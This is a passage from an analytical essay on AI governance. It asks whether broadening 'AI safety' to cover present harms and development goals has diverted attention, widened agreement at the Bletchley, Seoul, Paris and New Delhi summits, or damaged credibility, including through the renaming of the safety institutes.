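Psychologists have tested a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry", on climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about the climate (*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*). But the review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed, because other studies found that people worried less about the climate during the pandemic, discussed it less online and paid less attention to news about it.

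*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that catastrophic risks do not simply distract individuals from present harms. It adds that the two may still compete for officials' time and research money, even if the public can worry about both.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied researchers instead of the public. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to find the 6,442 that were about AI safety or AI ethics. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as "pure" safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors by their papers in the same way, then linked co-authors, leaving out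 anyone with only one paper.

In the study, 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field, compared with around half if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers alone and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

The separation between safety and ethics research is less complete than 83.1% suggests, because 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network were mixed, meaning they did both kinds of work. The three percentages fit together exactly if there are only two groups. For each link between the fields, there are then about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 links, or 83%, are internal. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Either way, the 83.1% figure doesn't show this overlap.

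They also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and would exist without any disagreement between the fields.

The scarcity of joint papers is not evidence that the two groups compete, because people tend to write with colleagues who share their methods. Two groups could also collaborate closely and still compete for the same grant. Better evidence of competition would be one field shrinking as the other grew.

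Figures in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) can test whether the two compete for attention. Language models classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, but the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 because the conferences almost tripled in size. Papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69 and kept roughly the same share of ethics research. The increase in safety's share therefore came mainly from machine-learning research other than ethics.

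Silva still thinks that safety is overshadowing ethics, and points out that in 2025 ethics made up only 4.2% of papers at the general machine-learning and language conferences, compared with 6.4% for safety. But the ethics share at those conferences was probably closer to 3% in 2020, judging by the proportion of ethics papers that went to specialist venues in those years. Paper counts cannot rule out that ethics would have grown faster if safety had not become so fashionable.

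People who worry about catastrophe could complain that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers in the same data were about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Most of the others were about understanding how models work inside, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave well. If anything is crowding out research on catastrophe at these conferences, it is other safety research. However, the count excludes preprints and company reports, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears, and some of the other safety research may also help prevent catastrophes.

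### Seats at a summit

Competition for attention should be easiest to see where time is strictly limited. At Bletchley, delegates split up among four simultaneous roundtables on risk. According to the UK Government's programme, three of these dealt with misuse, unpredictable jumps in capability and loss of control, while the fourth had to cover election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Present harms therefore got about a quarter of that session, though they also came up elsewhere. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries by the roundtable chairs, lists narrowing global inequalities among the three priorities from a later discussion of international cooperation.

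Work on catastrophic risk does not seem to have suffered when governments added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda in Seoul. The narrower summit at Bletchley had already produced specific commitments. *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events*, by CLTR, a think tank that took part, lists early government access to companies' models for safety testing and plans for safety institutes in Britain and the United States. In Seoul, companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese start-up Zhipu made further voluntary promises to adopt frameworks for keeping frontier risks tolerable, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes as the summit's most significant result.

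The Paris summit looks more like a case of other topics crowding out catastrophic risks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists its five workstreams as public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and "trust, safety and security". Ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risks by then, but the Paris statement contained none. Development had some influence, since the summit's head, Anne Bouverot, called for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to finance computing in developing countries. Human rights appeared as little more than items in two lists.

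Investment and innovation probably got more attention at the summit than either catastrophic risks or present harms. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to discuss opportunity and not safety, and *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes the summit as a turn towards action and faster innovation. People worried about engineered pathogens and people worried about biased benefits programs could both have been disappointed. If they blame each other for losing ministers' attention, they should at least check whether ministers had turned to investment instead.

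In New Delhi, "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of seven themes, according to AI Spectrum India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 to push global frameworks*. Safety may have had a smaller share of the agenda than at earlier summits, but more sessions. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, from an Indian government body, says that the organisers planned 500 sessions. If these were divided equally among the themes, about 70 would be on safety, compared with eight roundtables in total at Bletchley. A larger summit can hold more sessions at once, but ministers still have limited time to attend them. There seems to be no public count of sessions by topic for Seoul, Paris or New Delhi, and no record of how ministers divided their time at any of the four summits.

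*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) finds that African governments' AI strategies consistently put development first and generally treat risk as secondary. Development has crowded out risk only if those governments would otherwise have written more about risk. They may have cared most about growth from the beginning.

### Grants and staff

There is less evidence on funding, and it is older. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after warnings of human extinction from AI became front-page news, it gave the same group $1.33 million over three years. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms but did not say over what period.

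Donors did not abandon present harms that year, but a few grants can't show what they would have given if nobody had been talking about extinction. Money for catastrophic risk may also not have been diverted from present harms, because a donor who gives to prevent extinction may never have considered paying for research on biased lending. Comparing grants for both concerns from 2023 to 2026 would help most, but nobody seems to have compiled them.

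Staffing at the safety institutes would be an even better test, since an engineer who spends a month on cyber-attacks can't spend it on discrimination. But there seems to be no public breakdown of institute staff by type of risk. The British and American institutes narrowed their work in 2025, but that was a political decision, so we can't infer from it whether they had too few people to cover both kinds of harm.

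### Tools that serve both

Some researchers think catastrophic risks and present harms are partly the same problem. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated rumours destroyed trust in health officials, a dangerous epidemic would be harder to stop. The argument is plausible, but without estimates of how likely such effects are, it doesn't help funders decide how to divide a budget between the two.

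A more practical claim is that the same tools help with both catastrophic risks and present harms. An article in TIME says independent audits have already revealed bias in facial recognition and could also catch AI systems that subvert human control. CLTR, whose staff also went to the unofficial events around the Bletchley summit, says many of the discussions at those events seemed to complement the summit's work.

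Suppose a company lets an outside laboratory test a new model before release. The testers ask it for help with dangerous biology. They also give it 1,000 pairs of benefit applications that differ only in the ethnic group the applicant's name suggests, and check whether its advice changes. Both tests need early access, enough computing power and a contract that stops the company from vetoing the findings. Campaigners who secure these conditions for one test therefore secure most of what the other needs.

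Companies could also use one internal procedure for both catastrophic risks and present harms, though few do. Silva reports that NVIDIA's framework for frontier risks covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee. Most frameworks set no threshold at which the company must act on discrimination.

Incident reporting is harder to share between catastrophic risks and present harms. If a model gives someone usable instructions for a pathogen, one report is enough to justify an emergency response. A wrongly stopped benefit looks like an ordinary clerical error, and an investigator will notice discrimination only after sorting thousands of decisions by group. A reporting office that waits for alarming single events would miss the discrimination in the benefits program. The office would also need different publication rules for the two cases, because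 the claimant's lawyer needs the error rates for each group, while the details of a successful pathogen test may have to stay secret.

The researchers who would use these tools also use different methods. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated scores and only about 1% studied people, compared with 69% and about 10% of ethics papers. A laboratory that wanted to do both kinds of test well would probably have to hire both kinds of researcher, so the savings from sharing access would not include salaries.

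A tool that serves one purpose sometimes undermines the other. Silva cites studies that found toxicity filters and alignment training harmed some users, especially speakers of African American English. If a filter treats their ordinary speech as abuse, a company can improve its safety score by blocking what they say. Roytburg and Miller suggest a shared benchmark that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. This could catch such a filter, but only if someone first decides which kind of fairness to measure.

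## Whether a broad agenda wins wider agreement

Diplomats may win wider agreement by putting several concerns into one text, whether or not those concerns compete for attention. A finance minister in a country with no AI industry gets little from a statement about testing frontier models. She loses nothing by signing it, but she has no particular reason to send anyone to the summit. If the text also includes a scheme to help poorer countries pay for computing, she has a reason to sign, and may accept the paragraph on testing that the hosts wanted.

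But somebody has to pay for the scheme, and a rich country that would have signed the paragraph on testing may now refuse. The hosts can persuade it to sign by writing only that everyone "recognises the importance" of affordable computing. Nobody would refuse that wording, but the finance minister would get nothing from it because it commits no country to paying.

A bargain can win wide agreement if both sides give something up. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks, and almost every country eventually joined. The AI declarations contain few promises that would require anyone to give up much, so they are probably not bargains in this sense.

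### Counting the endorsements

| Text | Endorsements | US | China | Most specific undertakings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Support a research network on frontier AI safety; meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Support the creation or expansion of safety institutes |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Identify thresholds for severe risk, if possible with proposals before the Paris summit; share datasets for testing |
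| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | A platform for public-interest AI, launched by its founding members; observatories on AI and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | None beyond noting or recognising voluntary initiatives |

The last two totals depend on the date of the count. The Paris figure comes from the list that the Prime Minister of Canada published, but Climate Action gave 63 signatories and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64. Press reports on New Delhi gave 88 and later 91, before the Indian foreign ministry's list reached 92.

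Paris and New Delhi attracted far more countries than Bletchley, but this is not clear evidence that a broad agenda wins wider agreement, because Bletchley's guest list was much smaller. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Britain capped its meeting at 100 people from 30 countries, while France welcomed more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. Every country that the UK government listed as represented at Bletchley endorsed the declaration. In Paris, about 60 governments signed, out of more than 100 countries with somebody present, although some of those people were researchers or company staff with no power to sign.

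Following the same countries from one summit to the next removes most of this problem. Of the 28 at Bletchley, 25 endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement, 22 were on Canada's list for Paris, and 26 endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. By this count, the Paris statement, which included both human rights and the SDGs, had the least support. The six countries missing from the Paris list were Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Some of them may have signed later, and a missing name doesn't always mean that a government objected to the text.

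The bargaining argument fits the evidence better for countries that had little involvement in Bletchley. Three African countries signed at Bletchley, seven were on the early list for Paris and 12 endorsed the New Delhi text. This increase is consistent with development goals attracting poorer countries, but longer invitation lists would produce the same pattern. Nigeria and South Africa signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list, even though the New Delhi text is mostly about development.

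China's choices are harder to explain. It signed at Bletchley, signed neither Seoul text, then signed in Paris and New Delhi. It may have objected to the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) because the leaders undertook in it to promote "democratic values". But China also didn't sign the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which doesn't contain that phrase.

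The New Delhi declaration has the longest list of endorsers and the weakest undertakings. Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine all endorsed it, though they would probably promise one another little about AI. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about three pages. In most chapters the participants "take note of" a charter, platform or playbook that others have prepared, which doesn't commit them to using it.

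The text with the most support is poor evidence that including human rights and the SDGs wins wider agreement, because it omits both, along with safety. It covers skills, science and cheaper computing, which offer something to everyone, and contains nothing that anyone had previously refused to sign.

Covering more topics doesn't always make a text vaguer. The ministers in Seoul had a longer list of topics than the governments at Bletchley and almost as many endorsements, and their paragraphs on severe risk were more specific. They named dangerous capabilities and set a target date for proposals on thresholds, although they missed it. They put safety in its own chapter, where the extra topics did not dilute it.

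### Why Britain and the United States refused in Paris

Britain publicly explained why it refused to sign the Paris statement. In a letter to a fellow peer, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the statement, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. She did not object to human rights or development in the letter, and the statement's mention of sustainability was presumably not the reason for the refusal, since Britain had just signed an agreement on that subject.

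If Britain's stated reasons were the real ones, its case supports the counter-argument, because a broad statement lost a signature by being too vague about security. But the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with. A year later the same government endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is no clearer about global governance and does not mention national security. Either Britain had lowered its standards or vagueness was only part of why it refused to sign the earlier statement.

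The obvious alternative explanation is that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington. Downing Street denied this and said the decision was based on Britain's own national interest, according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK's stance on 'opportunity and security'* (2025). UKAI, a trade body for British AI companies, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. Britain and the United States both refused to endorse the declaration in Paris and both endorsed the one in New Delhi, which fits this explanation, but two summits are weak evidence.

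The United States declined to give its reasons for not signing the statement, the Law Gazette reported. CSIS says that the Americans "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and at references to inclusivity, diversity and environmental challenges. The Independent mentions similar reports about the words "sustainable and inclusive". If the reports are right, some of the language under debate here, on fairness and sustainable development, lost the statement an important signature. None of these reports mentions an American objection to the passages on human rights.

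JD Vance's speech in Paris suggests that human rights were not the main obstacle to agreement, because he raised concerns about rights himself. He accused European regulators of pushing American companies towards censorship, and said that the United States would not work with authoritarian governments that use AI for surveillance and propaganda.

A narrower statement would probably not have won over JD Vance. In The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he tells the other leaders that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". A text limited to pathogens and loss of control would have been entirely about safety, which he had not come to discuss. The United States had signed at Bletchley and in Seoul under Joe Biden, but Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. That change of government explains the American refusal better than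 any difference between the texts.

### Several missed opportunities

People worried about catastrophic risk disliked the Paris statement for what it left out. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign it, calling it vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

Amodei's agenda was fairly broad. In the statement Anthropic published, he listed three issues for the next summit. The third was labour market disruption, where he wanted governments to measure AI's effects and eventually make sure everyone shares in its economic benefits. A delegate from a poor country might well have recognised this as a development goal.

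Tasioulas, whose remark about Bletchley began this dispute, also thought Paris was a missed opportunity. But in *The Paris AI Summit*, he, Cofone and Green welcomed the summit's move away from "AI safety" rhetoric, which they said had focused on existential threats at Bletchley. Fifteen months earlier, Tasioulas had said that the Bletchley Declaration stretched safety to cover almost every value. These criticisms of Bletchley seem at odds, though they can both be true if the speeches were narrow and the text was broad.

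A year later Anzabi used the same phrase about New Delhi, this time because the text left out human rights. Governments can hardly satisfy all of these critics with one document of two or three pages. CSIS reports that after Paris some European officials were considering asking for an end to the summits because they had seen so few tangible results.

The host did little to defend the contested words either. CSIS notes that President Macron described the European model of AI as one that protects intellectual property, creativity and children. He chose these over fundamental rights and safety, which the EU had been emphasising for five years.

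### American votes at the United Nations

Votes in the General Assembly are on the record, so they provide another way to test what Washington objects to. In August 2025 the United States let the Assembly set up its scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote. The following month Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told the Security Council that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

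In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the 40 scientists chosen for the panel, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Later that month Kratsios repeated in New Delhi that the United States rejected global governance of AI, but the United States still endorsed the summit's declaration.

These objections are about who is in charge, so Washington would presumably have disliked a UN panel on engineered pathogens just as much. In late 2025 it also voted against a resolution on the risks of using AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, a subject central to the catastrophic-risk sense of safety. Russia opposed that resolution too, while a large majority of countries supported it. A narrow subject therefore does not guarantee the support of the most powerful states.

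The New Delhi endorsement fits this pattern. The declaration includes no UN body and respects "national sovereignty", so a government that rejects global governance could sign it without changing its position.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul summit also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which only companies signed. The 16 original signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu in China and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish, before the Paris summit, a plan for managing severe risks. Another four companies joined later.

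*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, a database of AI policies, sets out specific commitments. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks became intolerable, and explain how it had chosen them. It should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. If a company couldn't keep the risk below the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

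The commitments cover only frontier models. The introduction has some broader language, in which the companies agreed to prioritise research on "societal risks" and to help address "the world's greatest challenges", but none of the eight numbered undertakings follows this up. The leaders wrote about inclusivity and the SDGs in their own declaration. Because the documents were separate, neither group had to accept the other's wording.

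Compliance was mixed. Eight days after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, said that most of the original 16, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, which tests frontier models, showed 11 companies with a published policy in early 2025, although xAI's was only a draft. Seven had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had covered only AI that runs on its devices.

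By the end of 2025, the number of signatories that had published a framework had risen to 12 out of 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published one. Five companies from other countries hadn't either.

A company that has a plan may also have a weak one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published plans against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

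The worst results were in areas directly related to what the companies had promised. Every plan scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate, often because it used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Many plans say the company "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. Several judged their own risks relative to what competitors were doing, which could allow all of them to lower their standards together.

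There are reasons not to take the percentages too literally. The benchmark comes from earlier work by the same research organisation, SaferAI, and measures a very young industry against practices that older ones took decades to develop. Stelling and colleagues also scored what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do.

Even so, observers could say which companies had missed the deadline and which plans lacked a usable threshold. Nobody could list similar failures under the New Delhi Declaration, because it is hard to imagine what would breach it.

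The companies' plans also acquired some legal force. California's SB-53 requires the largest developers to publish such a plan, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own plan. In the EU, a company that has signed the code of practice can use its plan to help show that it complies with the AI Act. The Seoul summit doesn't account for all of this, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had plans before it, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes, and lawmakers could have copied those. But at least nine of the 12 companies published theirs after the summit, under a deadline that their competitors had also accepted.

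Britain and South Korea probably obtained these promises more easily because they had a summit at which to announce them. A broad summit can therefore help a narrow text by bringing people together, even if the text doesn't cover all their concerns. The same happened in Paris, where Britain rejected the general statement but signed the agreements on particular subjects.

### Human security and the landmine ban

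Diplomats had argued thirty years earlier about broadening the meaning of a similar word, "security". The UN Development Programme proposed "human security" in its 1994 *Human Development Report*. It thought that governments had worried too much about protecting territory from armies, when most people were more afraid of hunger, disease, crime or losing their jobs. The report described seven kinds of security: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political. Canada, Norway and Japan took up the idea in their foreign policy.

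*Human Security: Paradigm Shift or Hot Air?* (2001), by the political scientist Roland Paris, is the best-known criticism of the term "human security". Paris compared the term with "sustainable development", which everyone supports but few people can define. He argued that if almost any misfortune is a threat to security, officials can't use the concept to set priorities. The argument against the broad sense of "safety" is much the same.

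He also explained that the term had done so well because its vagueness held together a coalition of medium-sized countries, aid agencies and campaigners who wanted different things and might have fallen out over a precise definition. He recognised the coalition's real achievements, including the campaign against landmines. He advised keeping "human security" as the name of a field of research on threats to the survival of groups and individuals, but not expecting it to guide policy.

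The landmine treaty of 1997 was very narrow. Countries that joined promised never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They had four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, with extensions available for clearance. The treaty did not cover mines designed to destroy vehicles.

The negotiators finished within about a year of Canada's invitation, and 122 countries signed the treaty in December 1997. The United States had asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, but the others refused, and it stayed out. Russia, China and India also stayed out. More than 160 countries eventually joined, and they have destroyed over 50 million mines.

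This evidence suggests that a vague idea can build a coalition, but the coalition then needs a precise text. Supporters of a broad agenda can also point out that the treaty includes a clause on assistance to mine victims and requires countries that can afford it to help others clear their land. Poor countries with many mines had more to gain from such a treaty than from a ban alone. But these provisions were closely connected to mines, and the negotiators did not try to add schools or clean water.

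The comparison with AI has serious limits. A farmer in Cambodia is safer if her own government stops laying mines and clears her field, whatever the United States does. But most of the leading developers of frontier AI are American or Chinese. If 160 countries agreed on a threshold for dangerous models and the United States and China stayed out, the most important companies could carry on largely as before. The number of signatures is therefore less informative for AI than it was for mines, and a safety agreement between those two governments might achieve more than a statement signed by 90.

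Governments also knew what an anti-personnel mine was, and inspectors could count the mines an army destroyed, but there is still no agreed threshold for a dangerous AI model. Most armies could give up mines without losing much, whereas governments expect large economic gains from AI. Even the mine ban has weakened since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have decided to leave it.

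The landmine treaty is a slightly unfair example because it succeeded. Talks on autonomous weapons, a subject nearly as narrow, began informally in Geneva in 2014 and formally in 2017, but by late 2025 the delegates had still not agreed on a treaty.

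## Whether breadth has damaged the credibility of AI safety

A broad text can win signatures and still hurt the people who work on AI safety, if listeners stop taking the word "safety" seriously. Some people in the industry expected this as early as March 2024, when Albergotti reported on a discussion of the term at a committee that advises the White House. One attendee worried that the wider definition combined political subjects, such as content moderation, with uncontroversial ones, such as preventing bioweapons, and that conservatives might then dismiss all of it as "woke AI".

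Within 15 months, Britain and the United States had both removed the word "safety" from the names of their institutes. These changes make the warning look prescient, but they don't confirm the cause it gave, because governments can drop a word for many reasons.

### Four audiences

Technical experts tend to distrust claims they can't test, such as a claim that software is "sustainable development oriented". Breadth can also make grave dangers sound ordinary. Fearnley and Habli explain that psychologists have mixed feelings about concept creep in general, because it helps people notice suffering they used to overlook but may trivialise the most severe cases.

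Experts can object to narrow definitions too. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that overly rigid definitions could backfire and that people shouldn't casually divide problems into bias and content. He also worried that the public would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, so he saw risks in broad definitions as well as narrow ones.

A government that opposes diversity policies or UN development plans can find a reason to reject a broad text in almost any paragraph. But it could still come to trust a broad text if the addition is a right it cares about. The Trump administration, for example, seems to care about freedom of speech.

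Rights advocates have the opposite reaction. When Britain announced that its institute would not focus on bias, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. UKTN (2025) reported that the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing" and accused the department of downgrading its safety and ethics standards. Narrowing the remit clearly lost some goodwill. How much the broader remit had earned is less clear, since some advocates, such as Brian Chen, distrusted the safety label even when Kamala Harris applied it to threats to individuals.

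The public is the hardest audience to assess, although one minister has claimed to know what it expects.

### Britain's case for "security"

That minister was Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. His department's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change".

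He gave MPs fuller reasons ten days later, saying that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination" (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). This is his best argument, because somebody has to choose between competing standards of fairness for a benefits program, and a claimant might reasonably want Parliament or a court to do it rather than a team of scientists who test models for dangerous abilities.

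Kyle also had practical reasons. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, he wrote that the abilities most relevant to national security had shown "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months (Kyle, 2025). He added that his department was already dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people who develop solutions to discrimination. That support is useful, but it is different from testing the programs that welfare offices already use.

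Kyle's claim that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on" is more doubtful. According to The Independent, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute in 2023, wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the gravest dangers. Kyle may have meant that the institute was supposed to study bias but had never done much work on it. If so, the broad remit had done little for the welfare claimant, and dropping it can't have freed many scientists to work on pathogens.

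"Security" may be no clearer than "safety". According to Axios, specialists use "AI security" to mean protecting a model from hacking, data theft and tampering. Kyle meant protecting the country from people who misuse models. A model could be secure in the specialists' sense and still explain how to make a pathogen to anyone who asks.

Kyle used the new word, "security", loosely from the day he introduced it. His institute was also to study fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, with a new team working alongside the Home Office. These are serious crimes, but neither threatens national security in the way an engineered disease does. He still allowed that danger might come "from the models themselves", without any malicious user.

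### Four changes of name

Three other bodies dropped the word after Britain did:

| Announced | Old name | New name | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | AI Safety Institute (UK) | AI Security Institute | To reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications |
| June 2025 | U.S. AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | To free innovators from "censorship and regulations" |
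| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | To reflect changing priorities and the pace of AI development |
| May 2026 | AI Safety Institute Consortium (US) | NIST AI Consortium | To reflect wider goals, including innovation and adoption |

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the American institute's new name on 3 June 2025. In it, Lutnick complained that people had long used censorship and regulations "under the guise of national security". This is an odd complaint if breadth was the problem, because national security is the narrowest part of the safety agenda. He didn't mention bias, fairness or human rights.

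The strongest case for his version is that the renamed center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center relies on voluntary agreements with companies, and it will get their cooperation more easily if both parties in Congress agree that the dangers are real. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took a positive view, saying in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's "core mission" would continue under the new name, which reflected support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public.

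However, the word "demonstrable" can exclude more than social harms. In June 2025, a serious loss of human control over AI was still largely a prediction, so the word could also exclude the concerns of the people most worried about catastrophe. The U.S. Department of Commerce also gave the center tasks that have little to do with safety in any sense, including defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

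An earlier and less public document provides better evidence about breadth. The trade publication Biometric Update reports that in March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the institute, sent its partners a revised agreement with instructions for the scientists among them to remove the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The report is second-hand, so the exact instruction is uncertain. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) supports the general picture, reporting in April that Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach government scientists and their partners.

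NIST officials reportedly deleted both "fairness" and "safety", though they could have kept "safety" if their concern was that fairness was damaging safety's reputation. They may have associated the two so closely that they rejected both, as Albergotti's source had feared, or they may have disliked safety work itself.

At least one outside group looked specifically for the broad items. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal organisation, filed a freedom of information request with NIST for the institute's messages to its partners containing terms such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias" (ADF, 2025).

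The clearest sign that officials objected to breadth came that July. Trump signed an order banning federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots displayed partisan bias, which he defined to include "diversity, equity and inclusion". WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* reports that the White House also planned to remove references to diversity, climate change and misinformation from the previous government's guidelines for AI safety. It planned to edit the guidelines rather than abolish them, so it seems to have objected to these topics in particular.

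The changes to NIST's consortium suggest that breadth was not the main problem. NIST dropped "safety" from the name because the group's goals had grown, with more emphasis on innovation, adoption and promoting American technology. One of the six new task groups still has "bias" in its title, although its purpose is to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. NIST also said it was "restarting" the group on chemical and biological security, so that work had evidently stopped. If breadth had been the main problem, officials would probably have dropped bias and continued the work on biological security.

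The international network's change of name is the easiest to explain. In its founding statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety. A year later, two of the most important members no longer called themselves safety institutes, so the old name had become inaccurate. Britain took over as coordinator, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* does not suggest that bias or politics played any part in the change. The members have kept working together under the new name, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes a later meeting in Seoul.

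### Denouncing the SDGs in a debate about peace

The United States made its strongest attack on the SDGs in a debate unrelated to AI. On 4 March 2025, the UN General Assembly was considering whether to declare 28 January the International Day of Peaceful Coexistence. According to the United Nations' *Education for Democracy, Agreement on Conservation of Marine Biological Diversity*, the American delegate said that the goals had "lost at the ballot box" and that his country "rejects and denounces" them. The Assembly established the day by 162 votes to 3, with the United States, Argentina and Israel voting against.

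The Americans objected to several other texts that day. They opposed a day for the wellbeing of judges, saying it moved the "self-care movement" into "domains where it does not belong". They also rejected a resolution on education because it discussed misinformation and disinformation, terms they considered "intentionally nebulous" so that people could use them for censorship. Although the Trump administration and Tasioulas agree on very little, its objections resemble his complaint about concepts that become too broad.

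A declaration on AI that praises the SDGs therefore gives this administration a reason to refuse it. That reason isn't always decisive. Five months later the United States let the Assembly set up its AI dialogue without a vote, even though the SDGs are the dialogue's declared purpose. It is also hard to blame the goals for damaging the credibility of AI safety in particular, because Washington was denouncing them wherever they appeared. Its objection in this debate doesn't show that peaceful coexistence had lost credibility by becoming too broad.

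### Rival explanations

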